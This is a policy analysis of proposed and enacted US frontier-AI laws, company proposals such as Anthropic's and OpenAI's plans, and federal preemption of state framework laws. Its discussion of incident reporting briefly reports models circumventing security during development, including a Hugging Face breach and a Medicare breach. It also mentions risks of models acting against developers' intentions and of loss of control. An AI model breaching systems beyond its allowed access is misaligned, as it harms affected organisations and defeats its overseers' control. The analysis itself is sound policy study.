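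The most serious objection is the risk of political misuse. The Secretary of Commerce serves at the president's pleasure, and a president might want to punish a company that had criticized him or to help its competitor. A provisional order needs only a preliminary judgment, and the Secretary would not have to publish it. Congressional committees would get a copy within three days, and the Secretary could not issue a second provisional order on the same facts, but neither rule would allow Acme to resume selling its model.

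The bill lets a company go to court sooner to claim that the emergency power itself is unconstitutional, but its wording doesn't clearly cover a claim that a particular order was retaliation for something the company said. Judges are usually reluctant to read a law as barring constitutional claims, so Acme might get a hearing anyway, but it should not have to depend on that.

A delay of up to 45 days before ordinary court review is hard to justify, because judges can grant emergency orders within hours. Anthropic's draft bill would require the Commerce Department to persuade a federal judge before halting a model. Congress could combine the two approaches by letting the Secretary act alone for a few days and requiring a judge's approval after that.

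Even after an IVO had referred an imminent catastrophic risk, the Secretary would only have to consider issuing an order. The bill gives nobody else the power to issue one, so a judge could not help if the Secretary never acted.

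## What have AI companies proposed for a federal standard?

Anthropic and OpenAI have each published a plan for a federal law that would cover their own models. Both plans would require developers to publish safety frameworks and let outsiders check their work. The plans differ on whether the government should be able to stop a dangerous model and on how much state law should remain in force.

### Anthropic's disclosure rules of 2025

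In July 2025, while California's legislature was still working on SB 53, Anthropic's *The need for transparency in Frontier AI* proposed a short list of disclosure rules that a state, Congress or an international body could adopt. It presents the rules as an interim step until governments and researchers agree on safety standards.

The rules would cover only the largest developers. Anthropic suggested a cutoff of about $100 million in annual revenue, or about $1 billion a year in research or capital spending. Each developer would publish a framework, certify that it was complying, and release a system card with test results for each new model. The framework would have to cover chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harms, and harm from models acting against their developers' intentions. This list does not include cyberattacks that people carry out with a model's help.

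Anthropic wanted to make it illegal for a developer to lie about following its framework. It reasoned that a clear offense would make existing whistleblower protections apply and focus enforcement on deliberate misconduct. Acme would break the law if it released the model that had captured five networks and still certified compliance. It is less clear whether Acme would break the law if it admitted the breach, because Anthropic's announcement lists no separate duty to follow the framework. California's law prohibits lying about compliance and also requires developers to follow their frameworks.

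The announcement does not mention outside audits, incident reports or government power to stop a model. Anthropic argued that rigid government standards would be "especially counterproductive" because methods for testing models go out of date within months.

### Anthropic's stricter plan of 2026

Eleven months later, Anthropic (2026) asked for much more in its *Advanced AI Framework*, writing that transparency alone was not sufficient. Developers would have to follow their frameworks as well as publish them. They would also publish a report every six months on four dangers: biological weapons, offensive cyber operations, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other three worse.

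Within six months of the law's passage, each developer would have to start hiring independent evaluators. An evaluator would read the unredacted risk report, have access to the developer's most capable models and publish a review stating any disagreement with the developer's conclusions. This review would be much closer to an adequacy assessment than the Illinois audit is.

Anthropic also set out options for stopping unsafe models but did not commit to one. An agency could act if the required reports were missing, if the evaluator was unqualified or had too little access, or if a review found a significant risk of catastrophe despite the safeguards. It could then seek fines, a ban on releasing further models or, in extreme cases, limits on models already in use. One option would require the agency to go to court first, and Anthropic's later draft bill includes this requirement.

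Another option would bar the agency from acting on its own view of the risk. If government hackers found a danger that Acme and its evaluator had both missed, the agency might have no grounds to intervene. Fines under the plan would rise with a company's worldwide revenue. The plan lists failing to run evaluations, publish a framework or report incidents as grounds for a fine, but it does not list breaking a promise in the framework.

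The new plan's threshold is 10^25 operations, so it would cover Delta, the hypothetical company with the popular app. None of the American laws and bills compared earlier would cover Delta.

### OpenAI's plan to build on state laws

OpenAI published *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* on June 2, 2026, eight days before Anthropic's plan. It starts from the California, New York and Illinois laws and would have Congress adopt their common rules, including published frameworks, incident reports and whistleblower protection. Large developers would hire a third party every year to audit their compliance. Federal law would then override state laws on the same risks.

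Under OpenAI's proposal, CAISI, the government's testing body, would evaluate the most capable models before their public release, once it had enough staff. It could recommend safeguards but could not approve or block a release. If CAISI missed its deadline, the developer could release the model without penalty. CAISI would also certify private assessors, who would regularly examine companies above a capability threshold. OpenAI gave no figure for that threshold.

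In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a critique of OpenAI's text for the Institute for Security and Technology, Khan (2026) objects that an evaluator that cannot withhold permission is not really a gate. The deadline rule makes this worse, because the check would be weakest whenever CAISI was busiest. Khan suggests a time-limited extension instead, which would be an easy and sensible fix. Khan also asks why the country needs a new industry of private assessors for roughly five companies, when the government could examine them itself.

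OpenAI's June text would require reports only of incidents "involving deployed models". That requirement might well not have covered the Hugging Face breach a month later, which involved an unreleased model. By late August OpenAI had changed its position and wanted California to require monitoring while models are still in training or testing, according to *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026).

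On September 9, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer called for mandatory national rules in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (Lehane, 2026). Lehane also proposed a duty to give "prompt written notice" to any organization if a model circumvents its security during development and materially affects its protected systems or data. OpenAI did not tell Services Australia about the Medicare breach until the next day.

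Lehane also wanted governments to agree on when AI development should slow or stop, but did not say who would enforce this. He later told lawmakers that OpenAI supported the FRONTIER Act's independent assessments of whether safeguards are adequate. CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* notes that the company had not endorsed the whole bill.

| Question | Anthropic, July 2025 | Anthropic, June 2026 | OpenAI, June and September 2026 |
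|---|---|---|---|
| Framework duty | Publish it and certify compliance | Publish it, follow it and certify compliance yearly | Publish it, with consequences for breaking safety duties |
| Outside checks | None in the announcement | Regular published reviews of the developer's risk reports | Yearly compliance audits and periodic technical assessments |
| Thresholds | About $100 million in revenue, or $1 billion in research or capital spending | Over 10^25 operations, and over $500 million in AI revenue or $1 billion in research spending | A "handful" of leading laboratories, with no figures |
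| Government powers | Act against false statements | Seek fines, with options for blocking or restricting models | Test models before release, with no power to block them |
| State law | No position in the announcement | Override it only if federal law is at least as strong as this plan, and then narrowly | Override it on frontier risks, but support state bills until Congress acts |

Suppose Acme sets its threshold at nineteen captured networks out of twenty and its model captures fifteen. Under Anthropic's 2025 rules, Acme could publish that result and release the model. Under OpenAI's plan, CAISI could recommend a safeguard, but Acme could publish a reply and still release the model. Under the stricter versions of Anthropic's 2026 plan, an unfavorable review could lead an agency or a court to limit the model.

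### Other companies, investors and trade groups

Microsoft proposed in 2023 that the government license developers of highly capable models, which would go further than either plan. In 2025, Google asked the Trump administration for a national approach to frontier models instead of differing state laws. Meta opposed SB 1047 and later set up a political committee in California to support industry-friendly candidates. Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm with many AI investments, has long argued that laws should punish harmful uses of AI rather than regulate model development. These positions all predate the incidents of summer 2026, so they may not reflect what the companies would accept now.

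The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group for technology companies, wants one national standard. Its economist estimated that overriding state AI laws would leave the federal government about $600 billion better off through 2035. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that about $561 billion of this is extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption, and that the estimate rests on CCIA's own assumptions. The estimate covers state AI laws of every kind. States enacted 131 of these in 2025, by CCIA's count, and very few deal with frontier models, so the estimate is almost no help in judging the cost of a framework law.

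At a debate on December 1, CCIA's chief executive, Matt Schruers, made the better argument that conflicting state rules are hardest on smaller businesses, which may withdraw from some states. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that he faced Doug Fiefia, who now plans to bring back his Utah bill. Schruers's main example was age verification, where some laws require companies to check users' ages but restrict the data they need to do so. Framework laws apply to a few very large companies and mostly require the same document, so the argument is much weaker against them.

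### Did the companies' proposals shape the bills?

Several ideas appeared in a company's proposal before they appeared in a bill, but each of them has other possible sources.

- Anthropic suggested a spending test of $1 billion a year in July 2025. The federal bill gained a spending test a year later. However, Michigan's bill had one before Anthropic's proposal, and critics of the June 2026 federal draft had asked for a change.
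- Anthropic's 2026 plan raised the possibility of assigning evaluators to companies at random. Trahan's November revision of the FRONTIER Act would have the government assign them. The pollution experiment in Gujarat had made the case for this in 2013.
- OpenAI's June plan asked for outside assessment of progress toward AI systems that build their own successors. Trahan's revision would add disclosure and audits on the same subject, as Lau and colleagues report. But Anthropic's plan covered automated research too, and several developers' voluntary frameworks had tracked this danger for years.

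The dates of proposals and bills can also give a wrong impression of who influenced whom. The ban on false statements in SB 53 may not have been Anthropic's idea, because New York's legislature had passed a similar ban in the first version of the RAISE Act in June 2025, a month before Anthropic's announcement. OpenAI proposed government-certified assessors two days before Obernolte and Trahan released their draft with licensed verifiers. They are very unlikely to have copied the idea in two days, though they might have heard it earlier. Fathom, a nonprofit that promotes independent verification, says it developed that model.

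Lawmakers also influenced companies' proposals. Anthropic's 2026 plan expressly follows California's definition of catastrophic risk and uses the state's $500 million figure and 15-day reporting deadline. In July, Representative Scott Franklin, a Florida Republican and a sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, said that the bill focused on "the handful of companies" at the frontier, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). OpenAI's Lehane wrote of "the handful of well-resourced laboratories" in September, though the similar wording doesn't prove that he borrowed it from Franklin.

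The clearest sign of the companies' influence is that legislators built their bills around safety frameworks, a kind of document that Anthropic and OpenAI were already publishing in 2023, before any of these proposals.

Lawmakers have also kept provisions that companies resisted. OpenAI lobbied against SB 53 in 2025, arguing in a letter to Governor Newsom that companies should follow federal and global guidelines, and comparing state AI rules to regulations that might have slowed the Space Race. Newsom signed the bill anyway, and Lehane now lists it among the laws OpenAI has supported. TechNet opposed the Illinois audit provision without success. The FRONTIER Act includes emergency powers to suspend a model, although OpenAI had wanted release decisions to stay with developers. The act also sets a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, far shorter than the one in Anthropic's plan.

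### What would the companies gain?

One criticism is that the companies want laws requiring what they already do. Anthropic openly argued in 2025 that a law would standardize the industry's best practices and stop companies from withdrawing disclosures that were then voluntary. This would benefit the public, because a company under pressure from a rival could otherwise stop publishing them. But Acme would have little reason to oppose a law that let it keep its threshold of nineteen networks, so its support would be weak evidence that the law was strict enough.

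A second criticism is that safety rules protect large companies from new competitors. Darren Kimura, whose company AI Squared sells AI control systems, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the monitoring OpenAI wanted could create a regulatory "moat". A year earlier, when OpenAI was arguing for fewer state rules, it wrote in its letter to Newsom that large firms could absorb compliance costs but early-stage teams often could not.

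If monitoring and audits cost $20 million a year, they would take 0.1 percent of Acme's $20 billion in revenue but 3.3 percent of the revenue of a company that earns $600 million. The burden is uneven, but a company of that size can afford it, and a startup below the thresholds would pay nothing. Khan makes a stronger version of the objection, which is that audits and tests could impose a cost on a growing company just as it reaches the frontier. Nobody can judge how large that cost would be until OpenAI's plan specifies thresholds. Kimura himself accepted that the rules might both help OpenAI and be necessary.

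The third criticism, that companies support federal rules to escape state ones, fits OpenAI and CCIA much better than Anthropic. OpenAI wants Congress to override state frontier laws once a federal framework is in place. Khan warns that Congress could override them immediately, while CAISI would need years to develop its tests, so there might be a period with no working rules at either level. Anthropic would have Congress keep state laws in place unless the federal law was at least as strong as Anthropic's own plan, and compliance would not protect a company from lawsuits.

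OpenAI and Anthropic were also preparing to go public when Lehane made his September appeal, according to The Star's *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules* (2026). Investors tend to like predictable rules, and OpenAI had reason to repair its reputation after the Hugging Face breach. These are plausible motives for seeking federal rules, but they don't show that the proposed rules are bad.

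Defenders of the companies' role point out that much of the expertise on frontier models is inside the laboratories, and Khan agrees. Khan would let companies contribute evidence while a public body publishes the methods and makes the final decisions. Defenders can also cite the companies' support for audits, which expose the companies to criticism they could otherwise avoid. Representative Sam Liccardo, a California Democrat, told Saxena that both large developers and safety advocates supported disclosure and third-party auditing.

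The companies disagree, however. In September, OpenAI was the most supportive of bipartisan talks in the Senate Commerce Committee, while Anthropic, Democrats and safety groups feared that the talks would let the industry police itself, according to Gold and Wu (2026), in *AI risk warnings belie lack of consensus in Congress*.

### Money in the 2026 elections

The same split appeared in election spending. Leading the Future, a network of political committees that favors light federal regulation, has backing from the investor Marc Andreessen and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Public First, which supports stricter rules, has received money from Anthropic and its co-founder Dario Amodei. NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* reports that Leading the Future spent at least $54 million and Public First at least $63 million.

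The election most relevant to framework laws was a Democratic primary for Congress in Manhattan in June. Alex Bores, who wrote New York's RAISE Act, lost after Leading the Future spent $8 million to help defeat him and Public First spent $15 million to support him. Brockman was therefore helping to fund a campaign against Bores, although OpenAI says it supported the RAISE Act. Brockman's donations are his own and not the company's, but legislators deciding whether to sponsor a framework bill might not care much about the difference.

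The side that spent nearly twice as much lost, so the defeat doesn't show that money decides these races. In November, Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 1047 and SB 53, won a seat in the US House with Public First's help. Forty-one of Leading the Future's 48 candidates for Congress won, compared with ten of Public First's 17, but many of Leading the Future's candidates were in safe seats and had little record on AI.

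Personal donations were larger. Andreessen and his business partner Ben Horowitz gave $116 million, mainly to Republicans, and Brockman and his wife gave $50 million, according to *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026). Much of this money probably had little to do with safety frameworks. In September, the month OpenAI called for mandatory rules, Brockman backed out of giving Leading the Future another $25 million, according to a *New York Times* report cited in the Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’*.

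Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project, a group critical of the industry, argued that Leading the Future wanted to frighten lawmakers away from AI safety altogether. If so, it has not deterred Fiefia in Utah. But a legislator who decides not to introduce a bill leaves no record, so the effect could be larger than it appears from the election results.

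## Would a federal law override the state laws?

No federal law had done so by early December 2026, though the White House and members of Congress had tried several times. Congress can override state law because the Constitution makes federal law supreme. Lawyers call this preemption, and its effect depends on what Congress puts in place of the state rule. From 2028, Illinois will require Acme to hire an outside auditor every year. Suppose Congress took up the same subject and considered an audit every two years:

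- With a federal ceiling, Illinois could not ask for more than Congress did, so Acme would need an audit only every two years.
- With a federal floor, Illinois could keep its yearly audit, and Acme would have to satisfy both laws.
- With a moratorium and no federal duty, Illinois could not enforce its clause and Acme would need no audit at all.

Politicians use "preemption" for all of these, so the word alone doesn't reveal whether Acme would still face an auditor.

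### From the moratorium to the executive order

In 2025, Republicans put a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws into a large budget bill. The Future of Privacy Forum notes that it would have broadly restricted laws that "limit," "restrict" or "regulate" AI models and automated decision systems, and that negotiators cut it to five years before it failed. The moratorium included no safety duties in exchange. Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, forced a vote on removing it, and on July 1 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to do so, as Broadband Breakfast reports. That margin overstates the opposition, because even Ted Cruz, who had championed the moratorium, voted to remove it once he had clearly lost.

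Supporters tried again that autumn with the annual defense bill, which Congress almost always passes. President Trump demanded "one Federal Standard" that November, according to Jung's *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption* (2026). The attempt also failed (Tech Times, *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years*, 2026).

Trump then acted without Congress, signing Executive Order 14365 on December 11, 2025. The order directed the attorney general to create an AI Litigation Task Force with the "sole responsibility" of challenging state AI laws. It also made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for money not needed for building networks under a $42.5 billion federal broadband program.

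An executive order cannot override a state law by itself. The president can direct federal lawyers and, within limits, federal grants, but overriding a state law takes a federal statute, a regulation that Congress has authorized, or a court ruling. Broadband Breakfast reports that Alan Butler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, made this objection within days of the order.

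On March 20, 2026, the White House asked Congress for a national standard that would override state laws, but not all of them. According to Biometric Update's *Senate Republicans press national AI framework to preempt states*, states could still enforce general child-protection laws, including those on AI-generated sexual abuse material.

### What the order has done to framework laws

Neither the task force nor the funding condition appears to have stopped a state framework law by the end of November 2026. New York finished amending its RAISE Act in March and Illinois enacted SB 315 in July, both after Trump signed the order.

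The Justice Department and Elon Musk's company xAI both sued over Colorado's 2024 AI Act, which concerned AI systems that make important decisions about people, such as whom to hire. In May, before any court had ruled, Colorado replaced the act with a milder law based on notices to consumers. The suits may have helped persuade legislators to replace it, though legislators had already postponed the act in 2025. The government won no precedent to use against California, New York or Illinois.

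A suit against a framework law would be hard to win. The order suggests arguing that states are unconstitutionally regulating interstate commerce. But in 2023 the Supreme Court rejected that kind of argument against a California law on how farmers raise pigs, even though nearly all the pork sold in California comes from other states. A framework law requires less of out-of-state companies, which mostly have to publish a document and keep their promises.

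On July 1, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) voted 2 to 0 to seek comments on a policy statement under which a law like Colorado's would be preempted where it conflicts with a federal regulatory scheme. EPIC replied that the FTC has no power to preempt state law. Even if EPIC is wrong, the FTC's theory would be hard to apply to framework laws, because there is no federal scheme on safety frameworks.

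The threat to withhold funding may have had hidden effects, because legislators who drop a bill to protect a broadband grant do not have to give their reason. The administration's clearest success against a framework bill was in Utah, where it helped stop HB 286 without a lawsuit.

### Building a model and using it

The Great American AI Act, a discussion draft from June 2026, proposed new federal safety duties in exchange for a three-year override of some state laws. It would have stopped states from enforcing laws "specifically regulating the development" of an AI model. States could still have regulated what happens after deployment, and general laws, such as those against fraud, would have stayed in force.

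Published accounts disagree about whether the draft would have overridden the framework laws. The Washington Examiner reported that it would not. But according to a document from Trahan's office, described in Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, the California, New York and Illinois laws would be "federalized", while California's law on disclosing training data would be "preempted". Roll Call noted that the draft itself did not make this distinction. The sponsor's document is the better evidence, so the draft's federal audits every six months would have replaced Illinois's yearly audit.

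The override would have expired along with the federal duties, so Illinois could presumably have enforced its audit clause again after three years.

Laws on development are hard to separate from laws on use. The draft's definition of development, quoted in *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock 2026), covers a developer's work on a model before deployment, including training, fine-tuning and deciding whether the model is safe enough to deploy. Suppose Illinois required chatbots not to encourage self-harm among teenagers. If Acme could comply by adding a filter to its finished chatbot, the law would look like a rule about use. If filters kept failing and only retraining worked, the same law would in practice govern how Acme trained its model. A judge would have to decide which kind of law it was, and the answer might change as filters improved.

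States could not easily avoid the problem by wording their laws carefully. Bullock, a researcher at the Institute for Law & AI, cites a 2012 Supreme Court case about another California pork law. Congress had barred states from adding their own rules on how slaughterhouses operate, so California banned the sale of meat from pigs that could not walk. The Court found that the sales ban in effect regulated how slaughterhouses operate, and that federal law overrode it. By the same reasoning, Illinois probably could not have kept its audit requirement by making the audit a condition for selling a model in the state.

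Bullock concludes that the draft would almost certainly have overridden Colorado's replacement law and parts of a Texas law, including its ban on developing AI systems intended to produce child sexual abuse material. He is less sure about state laws on children's chatbots, such as Idaho's. Broadband Breakfast reported that 203 state lawmakers from 42 states signed a letter against the override in June, warning that the industry would "almost certainly weaponize" it in court. The signers included Doug Fiefia, the Republican behind Utah's HB 286.

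### The case for one national rule

Representative Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican who backed the draft, said the United States should not fall behind China "through a patchwork of fifty different state laws", according to MeriTalk's *House Lawmakers Unveil AI Draft That Would Preempt Some State Laws*. This argument, like the trade group CCIA's complaint about conflicting state rules, is weak against framework laws. It would be much stronger if ten states each required a separate audit under different rules.

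Trahan's office argued more convincingly that the federal government could implement transparency and auditing standards better than the states. State attorneys general would have kept the power to enforce the standards.

Bullock agrees with much of this. He calls the draft the best federal plan for frontier safety publicly introduced up to then, mainly because it let federal officials write detailed rules. He says xAI's published framework is bare-bones and California has no realistic way to demand more from the company, but the draft would have let the Commerce Department do so. Illinois similarly gave no agency explicit power to write rules for its audits.

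He nevertheless thought that the draft would do more harm than good as written, mainly because it would block laws that states had not yet passed. States have found it much easier than Congress to pass AI laws, so an override could lock in the rules of 2026 while models became more dangerous. The three-year limit partly answers this concern, but three years is a long time in a field where the number of states with framework laws rose from zero to three in less than ten months.

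Critics such as Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation complained that the draft would turn the current floor into a "federal ceiling". That fairly describes its effect on future state laws on model development, but it is misleading about audits, because the federal check would have been stricter than the Illinois one.

Bullock would have accepted a narrower trade, in which Congress overrode only the state rules on catastrophic risk that it replaced with its own. This is reasonable if federal officials do their job. But Bullock doubts that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick would prioritize the work, and an override would suspend the state audits even if the federal audits were poor.

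The sponsors also had a political reason for the trade. Obernolte had supported the 2025 moratorium and spent months looking for a Democratic partner for a preemption bill. He probably would not have supported the federal duties without some override of state laws.

### What the FRONTIER Act would preempt

The override clause in the FRONTIER Act, as the U.S. Congress received it in July, covers fewer subjects than the one in the June draft and has no end date. Accounts of the Act often confuse it with that draft. In September, for example, Saxena described the draft's three-year override in an article that was also about the FRONTIER Act.

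Section 9 would bar states from adopting or enforcing any requirement that "imposes new substantive obligations on artificial intelligence developers" in three areas: disclosures about catastrophic risk, outside audits and verification, and incident reports to government. States could still apply general laws, regulate companies and people who use AI, protect minors, and set rules for their own AI purchases.

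If Utah passed HB 286 after the FRONTIER Act became law, the state could not enforce the requirement for a public safety plan, but it could enforce the one for a child protection plan. California's training-data law would probably stay in force because it doesn't concern catastrophic risk. The state whistleblower protections would probably stay in force too, and they matter more because the federal bill has none.

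The clause also seems to leave room for rules about conduct. Illinois could no longer make Acme publish a framework, but it could perhaps still require Acme to follow the one it published under federal law. A state might even ban the release of unreasonably dangerous models, as California's SB 1047 would have done, because such a ban is not a disclosure, an audit or an incident report. The June draft would very likely have blocked such a ban. A court could still decide that a ban conflicted with the federal system, and the exception for laws on AI use covers only laws that impose no duties on developers over training or release. That condition suggests the drafters may have meant to block more than the clause's wording covers.

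The word "new" is also ambiguous. It could mean duties that states adopt after the federal law passes, in which case the California, New York and Illinois laws would all survive. It could also mean duties that go beyond the federal ones, whatever their date. The second meaning is plausible because the ban covers enforcing such laws as well as adopting them. The Illinois audit requirement is especially hard to classify, because the state passed it in 2026 but it doesn't begin until 2028. Congress could resolve the ambiguity by naming a date.

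The Office of Rep. Trahan describes the clause as matching preemption to the "governance functions the Act occupies". The clause roughly matches the subjects the Act covers, but it applies to more companies. The federal duty to report incidents applies only to frontier developers, while section 9 restricts state rules on incident reports from any AI developer. Delta, the invented company with the popular app, has a model below the federal threshold. If Delta's agent broke into a hospital, federal law would not require a report, and a state could not pass a new law requiring AI developers to make one. For Delta, this part of the bill would work like a moratorium. The parts on disclosures and audits might not, because they depend on "catastrophic risk", which the bill defines as a risk from frontier models.

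### Trahan's change to a floor

Trahan's November revision would replace this clause with "floor preemption". The federal law would then override weaker state laws but leave more protective ones in force, Broadband Breakfast reports.

The full text, which Trahan promised in an announcement carried by Targeted News Service, will need to specify how to compare state and federal laws. If the revision keeps the July bill's 72-hour deadline for incident reports, California's 15-day deadline would be weaker. If courts compared the laws clause by clause, the federal law would override only that deadline, but if they compared whole laws, it might override all of SB 53 because of that one clause.

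Audits are even harder to compare. The Illinois law lets Acme choose its own auditor, while Trahan's revision would have the government assign evaluators. The Illinois audit would add a second check, but a less independent one, so it is debatable whether it makes the Illinois law more protective. A federal AI law could follow the federal medical privacy rules, which leave stricter state laws in force and define what counts as stricter.

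A federal floor would give companies much less uniformity than Houchin wanted. The few developers large enough to need a framework should still be able to follow the strictest state's rules. The SAFE AI Act outline also promises to let states do more, but it doesn't settle these questions either.

| Measure | Effect on a state audit duty like Illinois's | Duration | Would developers need a framework under federal law? |
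|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 moratorium | Block it | Ten years, later cut to five | No |
| December 2025 executive order | None directly, but federal lawyers could sue | No fixed end | No |
| June 2026 draft | Replace it with federal audits | Three years | Yes, published |
| FRONTIER Act, July text | Unclear for existing laws, but block later ones | Permanent | Yes, published |
| FRONTIER Act, Trahan's revision | Keep it if it is more protective | No limit reported | Yes, published, with no reported change |
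| SAFE AI Act outline | Apparently keep it | Not stated | Yes, but publication is not settled |

### Voluntary federal programs

While these bills were pending, the White House relied on voluntary arrangements. An executive order of June 2, 2026, set up a program in which certain frontier developers can share models with the government before public release. Bullock says the National Security Agency leads the program and that it focuses on models' offensive cyber abilities.

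Ten days later, the administration used export controls to stop Anthropic from giving foreign nationals access to Fable 5, one of its most capable models. Bullock explains that, in practice, this forced Anthropic to withdraw the model from the public altogether. Companies that saw this happen may have good reason to join a program even if it is formally voluntary.

On September 29, Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. According to the Associated Press and other news reports, the companies agreed to internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but nobody can enforce it in court.

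Neither arrangement appears to require a published safety framework. The June order concerns access for government testers, and the reports on the accord mention no duty to publish. An auditor under the accord might therefore check Acme against an unpublished internal document.

Neither arrangement overrides state law, so California still requires the large developers among the signatories to publish frameworks. But if Congress passed a moratorium, a developer could apparently take its framework off its website without breaking any of its reported promises under the accord.
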